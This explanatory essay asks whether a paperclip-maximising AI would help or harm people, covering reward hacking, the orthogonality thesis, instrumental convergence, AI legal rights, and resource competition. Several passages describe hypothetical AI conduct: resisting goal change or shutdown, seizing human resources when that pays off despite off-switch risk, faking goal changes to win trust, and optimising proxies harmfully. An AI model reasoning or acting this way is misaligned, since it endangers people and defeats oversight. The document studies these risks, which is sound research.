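# Does maximising one quantity also advance another? Paperclips, human wellbeing and the agent's environment

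## What it means for two goals to correlate

In decision theory and AI research, a goal is a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent tries to make that number as large as it can. The number might be a count of paperclips or a measure of human wellbeing. An agent that pursues one of these quantities will usually change the other, because its plans use up materials, energy and people's time. For example, a steel company that pursues only profit still affects employment and air quality in its town.

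Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether such an agent raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the quantity it ignores, and they give at least four answers. Some expect people to do well under a machine with an unrelated goal, because the machine will need them. Others expect the two goals to compete for the same resources. Others point out that quantities which ordinarily rise together can stop doing so when someone tries hard to maximise one of them. Some researchers think the answer has to be measured separately in each environment. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because people who ask whether two goals "correlate" may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same agent in the same environment.

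### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This one would resist any attempt to change its goal, because a new goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thought a well-meaning team of programmers could build such a machine by mistake, and that it would turn first the earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

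Paperclips serve the purpose because few people feel strongly about them. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a site for AI safety research, contrasts them in this respect with curing cancer or winning wars. The entry traces the idea of a paperclip maximizer to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal and whose internal processes settled on a pointless one, though many readers have taken it to be a factory machine with a badly chosen instruction. How the machine came by its goal makes no difference to the relation between paperclips and human wellbeing.

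The difference between terminal and instrumental value matters here. An agent gives terminal value to what it wants for its own sake, and instrumental value to whatever helps it get that. For the paperclip maximiser, only paperclips have terminal value. Steel, electricity and a skilled machinist can have instrumental value. So can the machinist's health, if sick machinists make fewer paperclips, but the agent gives her wellbeing no value beyond its effect on paperclip production. Her own instrumental value is the number of paperclips the agent expects to make with her around, minus the number it expects to make without her after adjusting its plans. That value may be large, zero, or negative if she is in the way.

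Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and continued operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that whether such means are useful to a system depends on the system and the constraints it works under.

### Plans, environments and world models

What an agent brings about depends on its plans and its environment as well as its goal. A plan, or policy, is a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. The environment is the rule that determines how likely each outcome is under each plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the environment in a standard mathematical form, as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

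The agent chooses using its world model, which approximates this table of probabilities and may be wrong or incomplete. If the maximiser falsely believes that a ruinous plan would yield few paperclips, it will not carry out the plan, and its mistake will protect people. If it falsely believes that such a plan would yield many, it could wreck a town without getting the paperclips it expected.

How wrong can a capable agent be? Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anybody designed it to have one. Their proof is a procedure for reading the model off the agent's behaviour. It offers the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks, notes which one the agent attempts, and infers which one the agent's policy treats as likelier to succeed. Enough of these choices pin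 down the probabilities. For a transition with true probability p, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. Take an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.2. For an event that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.11. For an event with probability 0.001 the bound is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so a competent agent may still know next to nothing about rare events. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which fails in exactly the cases that worry people most. Nobody can turn paperclips back into a town.

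### Three questions in one word

The most familiar meaning of "correlate" is statistical. Take a collection of cases (towns, years, plans) together with their frequencies, and ask whether one quantity tends to be above its average when the other is. The collection with its frequencies is the reference distribution. The usual measure, with P for paperclips and W for wellbeing, is

r = E[(P − mean of P)(W − mean of W)] / (spread of P × spread of W),

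where E stands for the average over the collection and the spread is the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1. Since every term is an average over the collection, r describes the collection as much as it describes the two quantities, and somebody who changes the frequencies changes r.

A different question is whether an agent that maximises P brings about more W than there would otherwise have been. This one is about cause and effect, and it needs a baseline, the situation with which one compares the maximiser's result. Write m for the plan that the maximiser chooses, the one for which its world model predicts the most paperclips, and b for the baseline. Then

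gain(b) = E[W | m] − E[W | b],

where E[W | m] is the wellbeing to expect in the real environment if the agent follows m. Beliefs decide which plan m is, and the environment decides what m does. Where two plans tie for the most paperclips the formula has no single value, since a paperclip goal gives the agent no reason to prefer the plan that is kinder to people.

Two goals can also correlate across situations. Some starting points are good for many purposes. For example, a town with a power station and a railway offers more to both the paperclip maker and the doctor than a bare field does. To measure this, we can assign each situation s two numbers, the most paperclips that any plan could achieve from s and the most wellbeing that any plan could achieve from s, and see whether they rise and fall together across situations. Formal measures of instrumental value start from numbers of this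 kind. A high correlation means that situations with more potential for one goal tend to have more potential for the other, but it doesn't show how an agent pursuing one goal from those situations will affect the other.

### A town with five plans

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A paperclip maximiser controls a site next to a small town and can choose from five plans, knowing the consequences of each. The wellbeing scores use an arbitrary scale.

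| Plan | Paperclips | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 2 |
| Run a workshop | 2 | 4 |
| Run a staffed factory | 5 | 7 |
| Run a large factory that also powers the town | 7 | 8 |
| Convert the town into paperclips | 10 | 0 |

If all five plans are equally frequent in the reference distribution, mean paperclips are 4.8, mean wellbeing is 4.2, and r is about −0.03, so paperclips and wellbeing are almost uncorrelated. If conversions are rare, so that the last plan makes up 1% of cases and the other four share the rest equally, r rises to about 0.89, and paperclip production is an excellent guide to the town's wellbeing across those cases.

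In both cases, the maximiser looks for the plan with the most paperclips, finds the one that scores 10, and converts the town. How often others have chosen that plan doesn't affect its choice.

If the conversion plan is removed altogether, r rises a little further, from 0.89 to about 0.99. The agent now builds the large factory, which happens to be the best plan for the town too, and wellbeing goes from 0 to 8. This small rise in r therefore accompanies a change from the worst outcome for the town to the best. A plan that is rarely followed has almost no effect on a correlation, but it can still be the one a maximiser chooses.

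Computer scientists make the same distinction between correlation and effect in work on reward hacking, where a system trained on a proxy (a quantity pursued in place of the one that matters) scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true objective over the states and actions that occur under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less of the true objective than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as an agent told to maximise the exact opposite of what people want, which would do harm without a good proxy having failed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definitions. The reference distribution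 in both papers covers individual states and actions, while the one in the town example covers whole plans, but the same reasoning applies.

One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway ran freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The score for the true objective (the negative of total commuting time, so higher is better) fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

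Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a language model trained on a learned measure of human preference, and in a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true objective under the base policy, but the unrestrained optimiser did worse than that policy. The settings were not a random sample, since the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations came from earlier research that had already presented them as examples of reward hacking. The experiments show that optimising a positively correlated proxy can do harm in systems of some complexity, but they don't show how often this happens.

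### Compared with what?

Even when the plans are known, whether the maximiser makes people better off depends on the baseline. In the town, an absent or passive agent leaves wellbeing at 2. An agent that picks a plan at random gives the average wellbeing across the available plans, and one that maximises wellbeing achieves 8. The table below shows the gain over each of these baselines for the original town and two variants. In one variant, a factory that runs day and night replaces the conversion plan. It also yields 10 paperclips but leaves wellbeing at 3. In the other variant, only the first four plans exist.

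| What the maximiser does | Gain over an idle agent | Gain over a random plan | Gain over a wellbeing maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts the town (10, 0) | −2 | −4.2 | −8 |
| Runs a factory day and night (10, 3) | +1 | −1.8 | −5 |
| Runs the factory that powers the town (7, 8) | +6 | +2.75 | 0 |

People could agree on every fact about the middle row and still judge it differently, because the judgement depends on the baseline. The town is better off than if the machine had done nothing, worse off than if it had picked its plan at random, and much worse off than it could have been. The correlation over the five plans is positive in this variant, at about 0.34. Measured against a wellbeing maximiser with the same plans and knowledge, any other agent's gain is at most zero. That baseline measures how much wellbeing is lost by pursuing the wrong goal, while comparison with an idle agent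 helps someone decide whether to switch the machine on.

"No agent" can mean several things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several versions of it while designing agents that avoid needless disruption. One version is the state of the world when the agent started. Another is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing. The two differ whenever the world changes by itself. If a drought would have cut the idle town's wellbeing from 2 to 1, a plan that ends at 1.5 is a loss compared with the starting state but a gain compared with inaction.

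Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show what happens when an agent is penalised for departing from a baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the far end, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, the vase is broken there, so the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The researchers avoided both results with a third baseline, which is recalculated at every step as the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

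For their agents, doing nothing meant standing still. Another possible baseline is a world in which nobody switched the machine on. That comparison may give a different result, since the people who paid for a paperclip machine might have spent the money on a school instead. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always a harmless baseline. If an agent already runs a town's water pumps, doing nothing would cause a great deal of damage, and almost any plan would look beneficial by comparison.

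The question about situations needs no baseline, and its answer can be the opposite of what the gain suggests. A poorer town might have only two possible plans, staying idle or running the workshop. An agent there can get at most 2 paperclips or at most 4 units of wellbeing, compared with at most 10 or at most 8 in the original, richer town. The richer town is therefore better for both goals. But if a paperclip maximiser chooses the plan, the residents end up with 4 units of wellbeing in the poorer town, where it runs the workshop, and 0 in the richer one.

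### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of the paperclip maximiser nearly always cite the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He presents the thesis as a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the usual practical lesson that a trained system can be highly capable without caring about human welfare.

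A separate claim is that an intelligent agent would give up a goal such as maximising paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the agent would see that killing people for paperclips is wrong, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) bases the claim on the view that intelligence and values cannot be separated. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon that the agent would judge any change of goal by the number of paperclips it leads to. It adds that their conclusion requires objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and that compel anyone who knows them to act accordingly.

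Even if the orthogonality thesis is true and the agent keeps its goal, we can't yet tell what will happen to the town. With the same goal and the same intelligence, the agent destroys the town when conversion is possible and powers it when conversion is not. The thesis is about how an agent's intelligence relates to its final goals, not how the outcomes of two different goals move together. Statisticians also use "orthogonal" for quantities that do not correlate, so a reader may mistakenly take the thesis to mean that paperclips and wellbeing are unrelated.

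Intelligence affects the result because it affects which plans an agent can find. A less intelligent maximiser that never thought of conversion would build the large factory, which is the best outcome for the town. An even less intelligent one that could think only of the workshop would leave people at 4. So in this town, more intelligence first helps people and later ruins them, though with other scores the order could be reversed.

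Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. In some situations, its best way to get them might be to promote human welfare. If its situation then changed so that it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour would change at once while its goal stayed the same.

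## The view that a paperclip maximiser would benefit people because it needs them

Like Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, a paperclip maximiser might do best by cooperating with people. Optimists expect this to hold, perhaps for a long time, because the machine would start out in a world that people run. People own the computers, operate the power stations and steelworks, and know many things that nobody has written down, such as how to keep an old rolling mill going. The easiest way for the machine to get steel wire would therefore be to buy it.

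In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher (2026), make a detailed case that people and AI systems of roughly human ability could both gain, even when their goals conflict. They argue that people could stay better than such systems at some work, because the data to train a machine for it are hard to get, or because a robot with few sensors handles delicate things worse than a human hand does. They don't expect people's general lead in physical work to last very long, but people would lose their lead entirely only if machines became more efficient at every task worth paying for.

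Fighting people would also destroy resources that the machine could use. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40% on average, so both would prefer a settlement that gave each of them more than that. War would also damage things that both sides need, such as the electricity grid, the ports, and a legal order in which suppliers deliver what they promised. If the machine had a 90% chance of winning, though, it could expect 72% from fighting and people could expect 8%, so people might have to accept a share only slightly above 8%.

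An agent that depends on workers may also invest in them. American firms pay for factories and skills abroad for this reason, and Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to do likewise by paying for technology that lets people do new kinds of work. If they are right, people end up better off than if the agent had done nothing.

### Comparative advantage

Even a machine that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, and David Ricardo gave the classic account of it in the early nineteenth century. It depends much more on what each party gives up to make something than on how fast each works.

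Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 100 paperclips or 100 units of food, and a person can make either 2 paperclips or 1 unit of food. For each unit of food, the machine gives up 1 paperclip and the person gives up 2, so the machine gives up less to make food. The person gives up less to make paperclips, although she makes them at a fiftieth of the machine's speed, because she gives up only half a unit of food for each one, while the machine gives up a whole unit.

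Suppose they trade at 1.5 paperclips per unit of food. In an hour and a half, the person could produce 1.5 units of food herself. If she instead makes 3 paperclips in that time and sells them, she gets 2 units, a gain of 0.5. The machine spends 72 seconds producing those 2 units, when it could have made 2 paperclips, and receives 3 in exchange, a gain of 1.

Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Although it could maintain its own servers better than any technician, any computing time it uses to steer repair robots is time it can't use to find primes. It may therefore prefer to hire a technician and give her something it can easily provide in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. Since there are infinitely many primes, the AI will always have a better use for its computers than steering robots.

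### When trade helps people

Self-interested trade benefits people only under certain conditions, the first of which is secure property. Suppose each side of a sale has 1 unit of value if nothing happens and 3 if both keep their word. If only one side does, the cheat ends up with 5 and the victim with 0. Each side then does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and since both can see this, they don't trade. An enforceable contract makes keeping one's word the better choice. In the version Salib and Goldstein use, a court makes the cheat compensate the victim, which leaves both with 2.

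Competition between machines determines how the gain from trade is divided. In the paperclip example, any price between 1 and 2 paperclips per unit of food leaves neither side worse off. A machine with no rivals can charge close to 2. At a price of 2, the person's 3 paperclips buy 1.5 units of food, which is what she could have produced by herself, so she can gain almost nothing from working for a machine fifty times as productive as she is. Several machines bidding against each other would push the price towards 1, at which her 3 paperclips would buy 3 units, twice as much food.

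A trade that benefits both parties can also harm someone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, discuss such harms as externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. Smoke from a paperclip factory is one example, and a change in prices can be another. Suppose a neighbour who can only grow food sold each unit for 2 paperclips before the machine came, and now gets 1.5. The new trade has made her poorer, although she took no part in it. Korinek and Balwit include falling wages among the externalities of AI systems that displace workers. They also point out that externalities can be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than it benefits its developer.

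### Legal rights for AI systems

Under present law an AI system cannot hold property securely, because it is itself property. Its owner may retrain it, delete it or take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue that this pushes people and AI systems towards a war that the two sides would not choose if they decided together. They model the situation as a two-player game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. In this model, people attack an AI by shutting it down or retraining it.

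If both players ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Only the order of these figures matters, not their exact values. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both players therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

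A treaty not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose that people give AI systems the ordinary legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for some computing time, and later sell another. These bargains are small enough for courts to enforce. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, then after 1,667 bargains a side has gained more from peaceful trade than it would have from attacking.

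Trade is still not the only stable result, because a player that expects an attack does best to attack too. For trade to last, each has to believe that the other means to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think the law could create that belief, especially if people granted the rights early. Giving rights to AI systems that people could simply exploit would be a sacrifice, which an AI could take as a sign that people meant to cooperate. The players must also not know which exchange will be the last. If they did, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting that attack would give each a reason to attack before the previous exchange, and so on back to the first.

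The figure of 1,667 depends on two simplifications. One is that future exchanges count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein note that they leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. But if a player values each exchange 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, so trade never becomes worth as much as a successful surprise attack. A one-in-a-thousand chance after each exchange that trade will stop has the same effect.

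The model's other simplification, which matters more for paperclips, is that a successful attacker receives 5,000 once and the game stops. A paperclip maximiser that won would keep making paperclips with everything it had taken. If those resources brought in more per day than trade had, a longer future would make attack more attractive. The model therefore supports the case for trade only where people's continued work is worth more to the machine than the best other use of what they own and consume.

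Salib and Goldstein support their model with evidence about human trade. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is good evidence that a financial stake can change how people vote. But a paperclip maximiser might be able to replace its human trading partners with machines, which none of the people in these cases could have done.

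Salib and Goldstein first posted their paper in August 2024. Two days later, Barnett (2024) wrote in a forum post with the same title, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the paper matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI. A later post, *Beyond Control*, uses the argument to criticise safety strategies that rely on guardrails and imposed duties, calling them dangerously unstable.

### The plan has to beat every other plan

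Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, altogether rejects the argument that a paperclip maximiser would benefit people because they are useful to it. The entry argues that for any plan that is kind to people and yields some paperclips, there is generally an unkind plan that yields more, and the agent will keep searching until it finds that plan. Its main example is trade under comparative advantage. Trading with people would produce paperclips, but taking people apart and using their atoms to build specialised paperclip machinery would produce more.

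In the notation for plans, with P for paperclips, comparative advantage shows that

E[P | trade] > E[P | no trade].

Before a maximiser chooses to trade, it must expect that

E[P | trade] ≥ E[P | π] for every plan π that it could follow.

The first statement compares trade with one alternative, and the second with all of them. Ricardo's theorem implies only the first because it takes each party's holdings as given. It covers what the person can do with her land, tools and time and what the machine can do with its own equipment, but not a plan in which the machine takes the person's holdings.

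Suppose that the land, fuel and water that keep the person alive could run a second machine, which would make 150 paperclips in an hour and a half. The three plans then compare as follows, ignoring the resources used in the seizure itself.

| Plan, over 1.5 hours | Paperclips for the agent | Food for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 150 | 1.5 |
| Trade at 1.5 paperclips per unit of food | 151 | 2 |
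| Seize her supplies and run a second machine | 300 | 0 |

Trade leaves both the agent and the person better off than no trade, as the theorem implies, but the agent would make more paperclips by using the person's supplies to run another machine. This is true even if each person consumes little. If running one more machine required the supplies of fifty people, each person's share would still yield 3 paperclips, compared with the 1 that the agent gets by trading with that person.

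If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 1 paperclip for each unit of food, so the same bargain still brings it 1 paperclip, while the second machine now makes 1,500. Salib and Goldstein argue that more capable systems often gain more from trade because their time is worth more. This is true when they improve mainly at what they value most. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 paperclips an hour but still does only 100 units of maintenance. A person who does 1.5 units of maintenance in an hour and a half saves it 15 paperclips. She could have made 3 in that time, so they have a gain of up to 12 to share, which is much more than 1 but still far below 1,500.

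Arbital responds similarly to the argument that an agent might keep people for the suggestions their varied experience lets them make. According to the entry, the agent would learn more by storing the contents of their brains and simulating a much wider range of minds and circumstances. The entry also warns against wishful thinking. An employee who asks for a raise "for the good of the company" may, on hearing that the money could buy computers, begin to persuade himself that computers aren't much use. Somebody who wants the machine to spare people can easily persuade himself in the same way that the alternatives to trading with them aren't much use.

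But the argument depends on the word "generally", which the entry supports with examples but no proof. The entry suggests comparing how many paperclips would come from any plan that is kind to people with how many would come from turning every reachable galaxy into paperclips. That comparison is fair for an agent that can reach galaxies, but trade may be the best plan available to one that cannot yet run a steelworks.

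### What could make seizure the worse plan

One answer is that the machine may be short of something people don't need. The third row of the table assumes that a person's supplies could run another machine. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do best to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark". But they think advanced computer chips are another plausible bottleneck, and people don't need those to live. If the agent has no spare machine to run on the person's supplies, the third row falls from 300 paperclips to 150, and trade comes out ahead by one paperclip.

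This answer depends on facts about production: which input limits the agent, whether people use that input, and how long the shortage lasts. Chip factories need electricity, water and land, so an agent that tries to end a chip shortage may compete with people for them. Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about powerful systems, which might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. Even then, comparative advantage only guarantees people a better deal than they would get without trade. If people no longer had the land to feed themselves, that deal could be less than they need to live on. Working horses lost their place in the economy even though they could still pull carts.

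The effort and risk of seizure may also deter the agent. Suppose the machine will be switched off if an attempt fails. Trade would bring 151 paperclips and a successful seizure 300, so the agent should attempt seizure only if it expects to succeed more than half the time. The danger to people grows with their number. With fifty people, each with supplies that could run a machine, trade would bring 200 paperclips and a successful seizure 7,650, so the agent need only estimate its chance of success at about 2.6%.

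Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to make an attack less attractive. One is an off switch, which would deter even if it worked only some of the time. The other is a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI badly but people only modestly, since most everyday computing runs on older kinds of chip. Both work only if the agent knows about them and can't disable them first. Salib and Goldstein expect neither deterrence nor legal rights to protect anyone against a system that could win while losing little and risking almost nothing.

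If there are many powerful agents, one that attacks people may have to deal with the others. Some may depend on human workers and customers, and some may worry that the attacker will turn on them next. This argument works only if the agents are of similar strength, have different goals, and cannot agree on how to divide what people own, none of which is certain. Salib and Goldstein model all AI systems as a single player, which they think may be realistic because millions of copies with the same goal could act as one. They oppose an AI right to reproduce partly because easy coordination among copies could remove the incentive to keep the peace.

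Once AI systems own property and make contracts, they have something to lose, so a court can punish them with fines or bar them from a line of business. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, such as a ban on improving their own abilities without human oversight and limits on buying weapons or political influence. The penalties would have to reflect how far an offence helped the agent become ungovernable, since it might do no immediate damage.

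This works only if the police and the courts remain stronger than the offender, the agent expects people to keep respecting its rights, and it continues to find people useful. Salib and Goldstein say the rights will do little good once people have no comparative advantage left. They also say the scheme could backfire if an AI used years of peaceful trade to become strong enough to attack without risk. They still think the rights are worth granting to systems of middling power, because they expect a war almost at once if the rights are withheld.

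### Changing goals to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an agent might make its promises believable by changing what it wants. A contract also makes a promise believable, because a court can enforce it. Suppose the agent wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward. Once she has cooperated, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and if she foresees this, she won't cooperate. If the agent visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking the promise would count as a heavy loss, she can believe the promise.

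They illustrate this with a fictional paperclip maximiser that is still weak and expects its programmers to switch it off. A promise to look after them would not convince anyone, since it could break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. The first change makes sense even by its original goal, since a machine that devotes half its effort to paperclips makes more of them than one that people have switched off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, doing so no longer serves its goal. People keep their benefits after they have stopped being useful, because the agent now values their wellbeing for its own sake.

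Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually make such a change only if it expects that adopting the new goal will better serve its old one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. An agent far stronger than everyone else doesn't need anyone's trust and would keep its original goal. One that faces a few powerful others would probably make some changes. In an extremely competitive world, where falling slightly behind means destruction, agents might give up nearly everything they originally wanted to influence each other. People would benefit from that only if their cooperation was still useful to the agents.

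The changes an agent makes to its goals may not benefit others, either. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one has made itself hate any share below $80, it will probably get $80, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. Agents might also change their goals to become better blackmailers.

Another difficulty is that an agent could fake a change of goal. It would serve its old goal best by convincing others that it had changed while keeping that goal, or by hiding a program that would restore it later. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to know this and to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also expect agents that want trust to make their goals easier to inspect. People would therefore need reliable ways to read an agent's goal while it was still weak enough to want their trust.

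## The view that different goals compete for the same resources

A machine can make more paperclips by seizing a person's supplies than by trading with her, because she lives on land, fuel and water that the machine could use. Some writers on AI expect almost any two goals that require material to end up in conflict for this reason, even if the goals are otherwise unrelated.

### Instrumental convergence

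Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected an advanced system with almost any goal to protect itself, keep its goal from changing, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, covers any means that would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations.

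Agents that want the same means conflict only over things that one takes away from another, such as material, energy and land, and only when there is less than they could use between them. A paperclip maker and a home builder can share what they learn about how steel behaves under load, but they can't both use the same tonne of steel. Bostrom thought that an agent able to send machines into space could find a use for almost any matter it could reach, including the matter in people. How far agents with different goals want the same means is partly a matter for experiment, and a later section describes the experiments.

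### Growth and allocation

Suppose a town and a paperclip maximiser have 10 units of material between them, and each unit makes either one box of paperclips or one home. A new mine would tie up all 10 units for a year and then return 20. An agent with either goal would open the mine, because 20 units make more homes or more paperclips than 10 do.

| | Boxes of paperclips | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| No mine, equal division | 5 | 5 |
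| Mine, equal division | 10 | 10 |
| No mine, agent takes everything | 10 | 0 |
| Mine, agent takes everything | 20 | 0 |

While the mine is under construction, the agent and the townspeople would give the builders the same instructions. Once the mine has produced its return, they have 20 units to divide, and every extra box of paperclips means one fewer home. The mine has enlarged the feasible set, which contains all the combinations of paperclips and homes that some plan can achieve. This growth has moved the set's outer edge, the Pareto frontier, outwards. Allocating the units means choosing a point on this frontier, where neither quantity can rise unless the other falls.

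The correlation between paperclips and homes can therefore be positive or negative. It is 1 among towns that differ in wealth but all divide their material equally, and −1 among towns that all have 20 units but divide them differently.

The townspeople gain from the mine only if they keep a claim on what it produces. They can have 5 homes without the mine. With it, they will have 10 if the agent still agrees to an equal division and none if the agent takes everything, so they should want the mine only if they think an equal division is more than 50% likely. The mine itself may make an equal division less likely, by making the agent strong enough to take what it likes.

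Competition can also start before growth ends. If people need 5 of the units for homes during the year, only 5 go into the mine, and the agent gets 10 boxes of paperclips instead of 20. If it could keep doubling its material for ten years, leaving people those 5 units at the start would mean 5,120 fewer boxes. The loss is much smaller if growth has a ceiling, such as all the material within reach. An agent that starts with half as much then needs one more doubling to reach it, so sparing the homes delays the agent by a year and leaves it without the 5 units.

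### An objective that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of competition over how resources are allocated. It considers a machine that people build to serve them, with instructions that mention only some of what they want.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people care about. People's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's objective depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint, and eventually raises its objective as high as the constraint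 allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor in that state. The agent could lower it slightly without reducing the objective, which would leave some slack in the constraint. It could then use that slack to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the supposed final state can't have been the best one. In the mining town, an agent whose objective includes paperclips but not homes ends with 20 boxes and no homes.

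Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's objective is the sum of revenue and engagement only. If it shifts resources evenly towards these two, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and an observer would think the system was doing well for much of the shift. Utility then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

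The loss in this example is limited because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which losses have no limit. First, for any chosen level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and give people at least that much must be compact. Roughly, this means that continually changing the world in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. If both conditions hold, the agent eventually pushes utility below the chosen level, however low that level is, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough for it.

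Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of conditions that guarantees compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility people gain from a little more of attribute i, divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. It is enough that each attribute's sensitivity never rises as people get more of it and tends to zero, that utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that every attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint per unit.

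For example, let x be a town's stock of goods and y the state of its river, which is negative when the river is poisoned. The constraint is x + y ≤ 10, the town's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and the agent maximises only x. When x and y are both 5, utility is about −0.01. If y can't go below zero, the agent ends at x = 10 and utility falls to about −1. If y can go as low as −5, utility falls to about −148, and if y can go as low as −10, it falls to about −22,000. Utility falls this far because each extra unit of goods helps the town less than the last, while each further loss to the river hurts it more.

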